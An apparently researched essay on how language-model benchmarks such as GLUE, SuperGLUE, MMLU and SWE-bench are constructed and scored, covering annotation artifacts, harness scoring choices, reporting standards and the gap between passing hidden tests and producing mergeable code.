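| 29 December 2020 | SuperGLUE | DeBERTa | 89.9 | 89.8 |
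| 6 January 2021 | SuperGLUE | Several DeBERTa models combined | 90.3 | 89.8 |

The human scores were modest targets. For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave online workers short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then took the majority vote of five people. They called the result a conservative estimate of human performance. BERT, which had trained on 364,000 examples, beat the workers by more than 12 points on deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Nangia and Bowman found it difficult to write instructions for this task that matched the answer key.

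The task scores in *DeBERTa* (2020) show that the model's lead over people on SuperGLUE depended entirely on MultiRC. Without that task, the human average is about 93.1 and DeBERTa's is 91.9. The human score on MultiRC also looks doubtful. People got 18.2% of its true-or-false judgments wrong, and Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) suggest in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that poor pay might explain the errors, since nobody reported what the workers earned. For three of the other seven tasks, the human score came from only 100 test items.

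The choice of tasks also affected how the models ranked. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the SuperGLUE scores of about 55 models and recomputed the average for every possible set of four tasks. Six different models came first, depending on the set.

### Right answers from half of the input

Four of GLUE's nine tasks are forms of natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true. MultiNLI, the largest of these datasets, uses three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. To answer properly, a system has to compare the two sentences.

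In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypothesis alone. It got about 53% of MultiNLI right, and 67% of an older dataset called SNLI. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%.

The cues came from how people had written the data. Online workers received a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the SNLI instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence, one about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the possible one, and one about the pets on a couch as the false one. Workers tended to write true sentences by making the premise vaguer, possible ones by adding a purpose, and false ones by adding a word like "nobody" or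 "no". A mention of cats was also a sign that a sentence was false, probably because so many of the premises described photos of dogs.

Stronger models seem to have used these cues as well. Gururangan and colleagues retested three, and the best scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the classifier that saw only one sentence of each pair got right, and 72.7% on the rest. Some of that gap would appear anyway, since the second group includes items whose wording points to the wrong label. But 72.7% is still far above guessing, so the model must have learned something about how the sentences relate.

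The format allowed this because it scores only the label. With three labels, a system needs only a weak statistical cue to beat guessing, and the score doesn't show whether the system used the premise. A system that counted negations would have scored much lower if it had also had to identify the conflicting words.

But the cues came from how the pairs were written, not from the format. GLUE came with a small diagnostic set of inference pairs, which experts made by editing real sentences while keeping each pair closely matched. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4% on it, close to chance. Careful writing can therefore remove the shortcut without changing the format, although it takes more work. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in data written by language models, so using them as the writers doesn't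 help.

Experts had written the Winograd sentences without such cues so that simple statistics would fail on them. In May 2019, people scored 95.9% on GLUE's version, while no system beat the 65.1% that came from always giving the more common label. According to Nangia and Bowman, researchers in several papers excused their poor results by asserting that the task must be broken. Within a few months, teams had reached 90.4% by generating extra training examples.

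### What the common form rewarded

The case for GLUE's format is that it made general models easy to recognise. Before 2018, most systems for understanding sentences handled a single task. GLUE scores showed how much pretraining helped. The best baseline without it scored 63.7, while OpenAI's early GPT model scored 72.8 and BERT scored 80.2. Some tasks had little training data by design, so that a system would need knowledge from elsewhere. On one inference task with 2,500 training examples, accuracy rose from about 56%, near chance, to 86.3% in little more than a year.

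GLUE is unlikely to have started the move to pretraining, because its own baselines already used an earlier pretraining method, and GPT and BERT appeared within months of it. But it may well have helped these models spread. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and all of them reported GLUE scores. Researchers told Gururaja and colleagues about waves of papers that apply a successful model to one task after another. One said that BERT's high accuracy on new tasks had become so predictable that there was little left to report.

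Comparability was also a reason to keep using GLUE after it had saturated. *On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (January 2020) left out SuperGLUE because only two of the models it discussed had scores on it.

Even so, the shared format did not make every comparison fair. SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd task marks a pronoun and one noun phrase, and asks whether they refer to the same thing. The best score jumped from 64% to 89% with a model called RoBERTa, whose developers had used extra software to find the other noun phrases and had the model choose among them. In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) kept the model fixed and changed only how they posed the task and trained the model on it. RoBERTa's accuracy rose by 21.1% on the validation set, the examples used for tuning. On the test set, where they combined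 each method's five best runs, it rose less, from 80% to 86%. Part of the jump therefore came from turning the question into multiple choice, which the organisers had not ruled out.

Dehghani and colleagues object that the format favoured one kind of model. Seven of GLUE's tasks match two texts against each other, which suits a Transformer that reads both together and can relate any word in one to any word in the other. A search engine can't do that with every document it holds, because it would take too much computation. They think that other equally reasonable tasks might have drawn more work to different designs. GLUE's designers partly intended this preference. An earlier suite had accepted only systems that turn each sentence into a list of numbers separately, and the designers wanted to encourage methods that let the two sentences interact.

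Text generators can do well on a suite made of labels, though it may still favour models built to classify. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports that T5, which handles a classification task by generating the label as a word, raised the best SuperGLUE score from 84.6 to 88.9. T5 needed fine-tuning, and that seems to have mattered more than the type of model. In *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024), DeBERTa scored 68.4 on SuperGLUE with one example of each task in its prompt and no further training, and GPT-3, a much larger text generator, scored 68.9 under the same conditions. Fine-tuned DeBERTa scores more than 20 points higher.

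The suites therefore favoured models trained on each task's data, and gave little credit for attempting a new task from instructions. ChatGPT did badly on them. Declerck and colleagues cite a score of 58.0 on a two-option SuperGLUE task, where guessing gets 50 and people got 100. Anyone following only these rankings in early 2023 would have thought ChatGPT was a step backwards. But companies built such models anyway, so the format may have affected academic research more than the field as a whole.

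### What replaced the suites

Researchers first copied GLUE's design for other languages and tasks. *GeoGLUE* (2023), a suite for text about places, lists GLUE-style suites in Chinese, Indonesian, Polish, Korean and Russian. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2020) noted in *GLGE* that GLUE and SuperGLUE did not cover text generation, and built a suite of eight generation tasks with its own public leaderboard.

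Another project, Dynabench, asked people to write new examples that fooled a current model. Bowman and Dahl objected that if a test contains only examples the old model got wrong, a new model can score well without being better, simply by making different mistakes that the test doesn't include. They preferred fixed tests with better data.

*On General Language Understanding* (2023) described a consensus that the two suites had failed to capture the breadth of language understanding. By then, much broader collections such as BIG-bench and HELM had appeared, along with multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU. Many of the newer tests dropped the separate training set for each task and put the instructions in the prompt instead. They often still used short answers that a program can check and averaged scores over many tasks. T5 had already shown that a text generator can take such a test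 by writing out the label, so test makers could keep fixed answers after the field had moved on from classifiers.

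## MMLU and the evaluation harness, one test with several scores

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is one of the tests that followed GLUE and SuperGLUE. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2020. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and law. The model sees a question with four options in its prompt and has to pick one. One question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the right option is "via protein transporters called GLUT4".

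In 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B had two MMLU scores on the same questions, 63.7% and 48.8%. The difference came from the software that ran the test, even though MMLU's format looks easier than most to run the same way everywhere.

### From a question to a score

Researchers usually run such tests with a harness. One popular harness, lm-eval, comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Its developers, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, explain how it works. For MMLU, the steps are roughly these:

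1. The harness takes a question from the dataset and builds a prompt from the question, the four options and the word "Answer:".
2. It puts solved examples in front, normally five for MMLU, to show the model what an answer should look like.
3. It sends the prompt to the model and gets back either probabilities or text.
4. It works out from these which option the model chose.
5. It compares this choice with the answer key and records a 1 or a 0.
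6. It averages the results.

Each step involves choices that a paper may not mention, including how to average the scores at the end. If a model answers 90 of 100 law questions and 150 of 300 history questions correctly, it scores 60% averaged over questions (240/400) but 70% averaged over the two subjects. MMLU's official script averages over questions. Biderman and colleagues note that averaging over subjects instead changes the result by several percentage points.

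### Three ways to score a choice

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the harness has to turn these probabilities into a choice among the answer options.

The simplest way to score a question is to compare the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and take the highest as its answer. The harness ignores all other tokens, so a model can get credit even if it would have continued with an irrelevant word.

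A harness can also compare the full answer texts. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens a₁ to aₘ, it adds up the log-probability of each token, given everything before it:

log P(a | x) = Σ log p(aᵢ | x, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

Every term in this sum is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to get lower totals. Suppose a wrong answer has two tokens and a total of −6, and the right answer has six tokens and a total of −9. The harness picks the wrong answer, because −6 is higher. If it divides each total by the number of tokens, the same model probabilities give −3.0 for the wrong answer and −1.5 for the right one, so it picks the right one.

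Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens makes the score depend on how each model splits up text, a problem that BLEU also had, so lm-eval also offers division by length in bytes. A third correction subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question, which favours answers that the question makes more likely. None of these corrections is always right. For instance, a long wrong answer full of predictable phrases can have a very high average log-probability.

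Finally, the harness can score an answer that the model writes out. This method is closest to how people use chatbots, and it works with commercial models whose owners don't reveal the probabilities. But the harness needs rules for finding the answer in the text, and a model that writes "GLUT4" instead of "A" may get no credit.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used EleutherAI's harness to run the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. In 2023 users noticed that LLaMA, then at the top, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company investigated by running the test with three programs, including Stanford University's HELM harness.

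| Program | What it scored | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B | GPT-NeoX 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Berkeley code | Probabilities of the four letters | 63.6% | 55.8% | 26.2% |
| HELM | The letter that the model generated | 63.7% | 57.1% | 25.6% |
| EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 version | Probabilities of the full answers | 48.8% | 52.7% | 33.3% |

LLaMA was well ahead of Falcon in two programs and behind it in the third. EleutherAI's prompt also differed slightly, leaving out a line naming the subject and adding the word "Choices", so the scoring rule may not account for the whole 15-point gap. Hugging Face pointed out that anyone who had reproduced LLaMA perfectly and tested it with this harness would have thought their training had failed. Volunteers soon changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the models.

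This made the scores comparable but didn't settle which method was best. GPT-NeoX, an EleutherAI model, did little better than guessing when it had to answer with a letter, and clearly better when the harness compared full answers. The gap was far larger on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Biderman and colleagues measured 26.5% with letters and 72.4% with a "cloze" format, in which the model sees only the question and the harness compares the probabilities of the possible answers. After reading the model's outputs, they concluded that it wasn't following the letter format. Mistral 7B, a newer model, scored higher with letters on the harder ARC questions, at 72.4% compared with 50.1% for cloze.

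Giving every model the same prompt is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, because part of the score depends on whether a model has learned to answer by letter. Biderman and colleagues write that if the letter format had been standard earlier, they might well have decided their training data was garbage and spent many hours fixing the wrong problem.

The leaderboard has since closed. In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's tests with harder ones. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached the human baseline on MMLU and two other tests, and that some showed signs of contamination, meaning they had seen test questions in training.

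The new version also had a scoring problem. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the software had rejected some correct answers to hard mathematics problems because of their formatting. In February 2025 Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions, which raised the average on the mathematics test by 4.66 points and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall ranking. A month later, a post by burtenshaw on Hugging Face's site called the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several others. Hugging Face now lists it as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models.

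### Which tests get into a harness

Biderman and colleagues say that lm-eval is meant for running any test on any model, not for deciding which tests matter. Even a supposedly simple test can take many hours to implement properly. A small team that uses the harness doesn't have to repeat that work for each of the dozens of tests that a new model's developers may report.

Users can change any setting, but the defaults matter because many people just want a score they can compare with earlier ones. When lm-eval's developers choose a default, they first look for a procedure that most people who train language models agree on. If there is none, they use the test's official code, and if that isn't available, they follow common practice among evaluators. They put model trainers first because trainers are harder to persuade than evaluators and often don't let anyone else test their models, so others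 have to copy their methods to get comparable scores. As a result, the habits of a few large developers become the defaults everyone starts from.

Biderman and colleagues report that some developers even fine-tuned their models to match the leaderboard's format, down to the separator tokens used in particular versions of lm-eval. Because separator tokens are an arbitrary detail, this is good evidence that the format affected how people tuned their models. It doesn't show that the format affected which capabilities they studied, and there is no count of how many developers did this.

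A harness could affect which capabilities get tracked by making some tests much easier to add than others. lm-eval sends a model text and receives text or probabilities, so a new set of questions with short answers may need little more than a configuration file. A test that requires recruited users, weeks of conversation or a robot can't be added this way. Laboratories that run whatever the harness contains would then closely track the capabilities that short answers can measure, and track others only occasionally.

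This is an inference from indirect evidence. Tools and guidance built around harnesses cover the easy cases best. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) present a shared file format for test results and acknowledge that it works best for text-based tests of single models. The format only partly supports human preference ratings and tests that involve several agents. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent tests and adversarial testing from the scope of its best-practice document, although it says that many of the practices also apply to agents.

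Tests with human participants would be rare even without a harness because they are expensive, as TREC's Interactive Track found long before language models. A better test of a harness's influence would compare how often researchers used similar benchmarks before and after the harness added some of them.

### Answering without the question

Frederick Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a quicker and more objective alternative to marking essays. He later warned that standardised tests built on them reduced learning to finding shortcuts. Language models can also use shortcuts, and can sometimes choose the correct answer from the options without seeing the question.

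Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the answer options from three datasets. In 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorisation of test questions alone could not explain this. The models could sometimes infer the likely question from the options.

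In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, has ten options instead of four, so guessing gives only 10%, but the small model still scored 41%. A language model had written the extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that this made them easier to recognise. On TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, the small model scored 83%.

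These figures resemble the hypothesis-only results on GLUE's inference data and have the same limitation. They show that the options contain clues, but not that a model uses those clues when it also has the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with 820 questions chosen to expose models that rely on the options alone. None of the 12 models appeared to do so. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that such shortcuts are not the only reason models rank highly.

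*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faulty questions, reports that models did much better in the ordinary test on questions they could also answer from the options alone. But on questions where they had used a shortcut to do so, they did slightly worse than on the rest. Answering correctly without seeing the question may therefore partly reflect knowledge, as when a model recognises that only one of four statements about muscle cells is true.

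### Choosing an answer and producing one

A larger problem with multiple choice is that people rarely give a chatbot four options. Chandak and colleagues compared the format with what they call answer matching, in which the model answers in its own words and a second model checks whether the response matches the reference answer.

They first used MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose free-form answers a program can check reliably. They used Scott's π to measure how well each scoring method agreed with that program, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Multiple choice reached only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option on problems they couldn't solve without the options. Answer matching reached 0.97 even with a very small model as the matcher. A far larger model that judged answers without seeing the reference answer reached 0.72, so having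 the reference mattered more than the judge's size.

For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, people graded the free-form answers. Answer matching again agreed with their grades much better than multiple choice did. It also moved some open models noticeably down the ranking and several of OpenAI's smaller models up. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points, so the nearly saturated test could measure progress again.

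*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with newer models. The models answered 670 atmospheric science problems, either with the answer options shown or with the options hidden and a program they wrote to calculate the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with the options and 60.0% without them.

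Ran and colleagues then tried to explain the gap away. They accepted calculated answers within 20% of the key, and corrected the multiple-choice score p for guessing:

corrected score = (p − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

Gemini scores 92.7% with answer options and 61.9% without. Across six models, the gap was between 20 and 39 points. Removing problems with faulty answer keys, which had lowered the scores without options more, reduced the gap to between 12 and 27 points. The models' responses show how the options help. A model often calculated the same wrong value in both versions, but chose the nearest option when it had them.

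The gap probably still overstates how much unearned credit multiple choice gives. Some problems ask for several quantities, and a model can choose the right letter after getting only some of them right, so the version without options is harder. Options can also clarify what a question means. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions they checked because they were too vague without the options or had several good answers. Most of the remaining questions were in science and mathematics.

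Cost used to be the main argument for multiple choice, but Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more. Models given options tend to write more, because they work out an answer first and then go through the options. Comparability is now a stronger argument for multiple choice. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found that changing the judge moved the scores of the same free answers by up to 14.7 points on its rating scale. Chandak and colleagues found that rankings stayed stable across three matchers, but they had kept only questions with one clear answer and did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague or multiple answers.

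Multiple choice can also be made harder by adding options. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that some models with nearly perfect scores on a few options lost about 70 percentage points with a hundred, while Google's Gemini models held up well. Adding options separates strong models and keeps the scoring exact, but the model still only has to recognise the answer.

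### Standards for running tests and reporting results

EleutherAI's harness and HELM both try to make scores comparable, but HELM prescribes which tests to run as well as how to run them. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes developers for reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompts, citing Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra as an example. In response, HELM tested models with the same simple prompts and published every prompt and prediction.

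OLMES, a standard from the Allen Institute for AI, addresses the problem that GPT-NeoX had. For a set of multiple-choice tests, it specifies the prompt wording, the solved examples and the correction for answer length. It also scores each model with both letters and cloze and keeps the better result, so a model that can't answer by letter can still get credit through the cloze format. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is broader. It can run a single question or an agent with tools, and it records each run in a standard log, but it leaves the content and most of the settings to the evaluator.

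Two proposals from 2026 concern how evaluators report test results. Every Eval Ever, the file format from Batzner and colleagues, records who ran a test, on which model and with which settings, and it can convert results from lm-eval, HELM and Inspect. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish the model's response to every question as well as the average score, and presents OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million such responses.

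| Remedy | What it standardises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's harness | Code and default settings for each test | Which tests to run, and whether users keep the defaults |
| HELM | A set of tests and their prompts | Whether the prompts suit every model |
| OLMES | Prompts, examples and scoring for multiple choice | Tests with free answers |
| Inspect | The software for running a test, and its log | The test's content and settings |
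| Every Eval Ever | The file that describes a result | How the test is run, and any settings nobody recorded |
| OpenEval | The record of each question, response and score | Whether the questions are any good |

Recording results in a common file format can reveal when scores with the same name were produced differently. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Batzner and colleagues show that Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 or 8.79 on the same text, depending on whether the software averages over tokens or words. They also reran 14 of HELM's tests on three models and compared the results question by question. In one test, the official run and the new one used different questions despite the same instructions. In another, the official outputs of some models were blank, and HELM scored them as zero.

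However, a file can't supply information that nobody wrote down. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models for a few basic settings, mainly maximum output length and temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric. This overstates the problem somewhat, because neither setting matters when a harness only compares probabilities.

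For 98.2% of model-test pairs, the same study found a score from only one party, so nobody could check these scores against another source. In about half of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for how many questions a test has.

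Item-level data can also show that a test measures something other than its name suggests. One task in bAbI, an older set of reasoning puzzles, gives facts such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the OpenEval researchers grouped the puzzles by which models solved them, the groups largely followed the answers. One group held the puzzles whose answer was "sheep", and another held nearly all of those whose answer was "wolf". The scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals a model tends to name, which an average over all the puzzles would not reveal.

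Publishing questions and responses makes it easier for the questions to end up in training data. The proposal recommends delaying some releases, keeping some questions private and giving developers a list of items to filter out. It also argues that the extra work is modest, because evaluators already have the responses and only need to convert, check and upload them.

Governments have begun to write guidance too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidance in January 2026 on choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, which it describes as useful when time, expertise or money is short but unable to meet every need. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, released in August, that helps organisations build their own tests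 instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all" ones. A hospital or bank could then measure what it needs to know, but would find it harder to compare its results with anyone else's.

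## SWE-bench, coding agents judged by hidden tests

MMLU and most other tests in a harness score a short answer. Coding tests used to be similar. In HumanEval, for example, a model writes a few lines of code to solve a self-contained problem. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses real bug reports and feature requests. The model has to change the code of an existing program, and it succeeds if the changed program passes tests that the model never sees.

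### From a bug report to a score

Many programmers share their code on GitHub, a website where each project has a repository holding its files and their history. Anyone can file an issue, usually a bug report or feature request, or submit a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The project's maintainers review the change and, if they accept it, merge it into the main version.

Each SWE-bench item uses a repository as it was just before a pull request was merged. The model receives the repository and the text of the issue that the pull request fixed, and returns a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, so they check whether the patch fixes the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the human fix, so they check whether the patch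 breaks anything else. The model resolves the issue only if every test in both groups passes, and its score is the percentage of issues it resolves.

In one item, the documentation program Sphinx incorrectly formats a section called "Other Parameters" when a certain setting is on. A model trained by Jimenez and colleagues edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, so the edit failed a hidden test that ran Sphinx with the setting off.

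The average issue is 195 words long, and the average repository has 438,000 lines of code. The human fix changes about 33 of those lines, and much of the work is finding them. The task is far closer to a programmer's job than HumanEval is, and scoring is still automatic. In principle, the tests accept any working solution, even one very different from the original fix.

### What the filters removed

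Jimenez and colleagues started from the most downloaded Python packages, settled on 12 projects, and kept about one pull request in 40.

| Stage | Pull requests left | What the stage removed |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests from 12 popular Python projects | 93,139 | Other languages and less popular projects |
| Merged, linked to an issue, and editing a test file | 11,407 | Rejected changes, work without an issue, and changes without tests |
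| Runs properly, and at least one test goes from failing to passing | 2,294 | Code that would not install, and changes whose effect no test detects |

Most of these conditions exist because a program does the scoring. If a change has no tests, the program has nothing to run. The last filter also excludes most work that reorganises code without changing what it does, because the same tests pass before and after. Programmers spend a lot of time on such work because it makes later changes easier.

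SWE-bench's filters remove most evidence of design work. If maintainers discuss an idea and decide not to build it, there is no merged change, so the discussion is left out. When they do build it, the item keeps the issue and the final tests but not the review conversation. The dataset stores some earlier comments as hints, but the original experiments didn't show them to the models.

Later versions narrowed the selection further. SWE-bench Lite has 300 items that are more self-contained, mainly bug fixes, which Jimenez and colleagues chose to encourage adoption. SWE-bench Verified, from 2024, has 500. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), OpenAI and the SWE-bench team created it to deal with vague descriptions, overly specific tests and awkward software requirements. Removing vague descriptions makes the scoring fairer, but programmers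 routinely work from vague requests.

### The same model in different scaffolds

In the original experiments, the models received a set of files and wrote a patch in one reply, rather than acting as agents. Changing only the input tripled the score of Claude 2, a model from Anthropic. It resolved 1.96% of the issues when a keyword search chose the files, 4.8% when it received the files that the human had edited, and 5.9% when the researchers also hid most of the unchanged code in those files.

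An agent's scaffold adds more choices, such as which tools the model has and how long it may keep trying. Epoch AI, a research group, warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. A newer model's higher score on that page could therefore be partly due to the scaffold. Epoch AI also uses only 484 of the 500 items, the ones it has validated on its own machines.

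One remedy is to give every model the same scaffold, as the SWE-bench team did in February 2026 when it reran its leaderboard with one small agent. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed scores that the laboratories had not reported themselves. However, a shared scaffold can put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to use other tools, much as having to answer by letter did to GPT-NeoX. Testing each model with its developer's own scaffold comes closer to what customers buy, but the models are then not compared under equal conditions.

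Budgets cause a similar problem. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports each model's results on a newer coding benchmark at its best level of reasoning effort, after five runs at every available level. This shows what a model can do when cost doesn't matter. In those tests, GPT-5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 4.8 but used up to four times fewer tokens, so a customer with a fixed budget might reasonably prefer it. Publishing the cost next to the score, as the benchmark's second version does, helps customers weigh the two.

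### From tests to training environments

The format spread because it works for almost any task whose result a program can check. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line, written instructions and a goal that a hidden program verifies. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes one of its tasks, which is to write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The hidden program compares the new version's answers with the original's, then requires the new version to be at least 5,000 times as fast on a set of test networks.

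Harbor, Terminal-Bench's framework for running agents, can also run other benchmarks. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety used Harbor to run a harder successor to SWE-bench. The center hid each project's history and blocked internet access to stop agents from exploiting either.

The same package of code, instructions and tests can serve as a training environment. The model attempts a task many times, a program runs the tests, and training makes attempts like those that passed more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A single format can then determine both what researchers measure and what they train models to do.

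SWE-bench had training data from the start, but it was for imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Jimenez and colleagues collected 19,000 issues and their human-written fixes from 37 other projects and trained two models to imitate the fixes. Imitation doesn't require tests, so they could include changes that had none. Reinforcement learning from test results can't use those changes, so it brings back the benchmark's requirement that changes come with tests. The 2024 study on repository structure also trained small models to resolve issues, and ran all its issue-resolution experiments on SWE-bench Verified.

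Jimenez and colleagues also accidentally taught their models to edit every file in the prompt, because the training prompts contained exactly the files that the human had edited. The models did surprisingly badly when a search program chose the files, many of which needed no change. Companies with much larger models rarely publish enough about their training to show how common such behavior is.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

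Jimenez and colleagues warned that passing tests was not enough, because models' code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than code written by people. METR, a non-profit known for its time-horizon measure of agent progress, has tried to find out how much this matters.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Human maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve them. The agent passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as written.

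| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji stored as several characters. The maintainers' 26 tests check, for example, that a family emoji stays whole, but they do not check whether the next programmer can understand the function or find its documentation.

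METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time for the whole task. This estimate is very rough because it is based on four patches. The projects also have unusually high standards, and METR spent only a few hours improving the agent's instructions. Telling the agent to follow each project's documentation rules might have removed some of the problems.

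A larger study answered some of these objections. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified and had them review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 of the human fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

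METR used this figure to adjust the models' results:

adjusted merge rate = share of the model's patches accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rates were 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

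The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. They had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Reviewers might also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would raise the 68%. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The study supports METR's main claim that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean an agent can finish 60% of such issues unaided. It doesn't show that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches.

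In the same study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly tied on the tests, passing them on 61 and 63 of the 95 issues. But the maintainers who reviewed the code found GPT-5's code to be substantially lower in quality than that of Anthropic's models, which would matter to someone choosing a model for a long-lived project.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

In the six months between late 2025 and early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

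The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem from the pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out such tests but missed this one. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. For example, one pull request to a mathematics library had fixed three issues, but the model was given only one of them.

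These flaws come from using tests for a purpose they weren't written for. A programmer who adds a test to a pull request wants to check that particular change, so the test needn't be fair to someone who solves the problem differently.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of items were flawed, though it now labels the benchmark "flawed". METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue, which suggests an even smaller problem. But 27 issues is a small sample, and the review could miss unfair tests if the patches that failed them were also wrong. If OpenAI is right, a model that knew nothing about the hidden tests would struggle to get much above 84%, so the best scores were already close to saturation.

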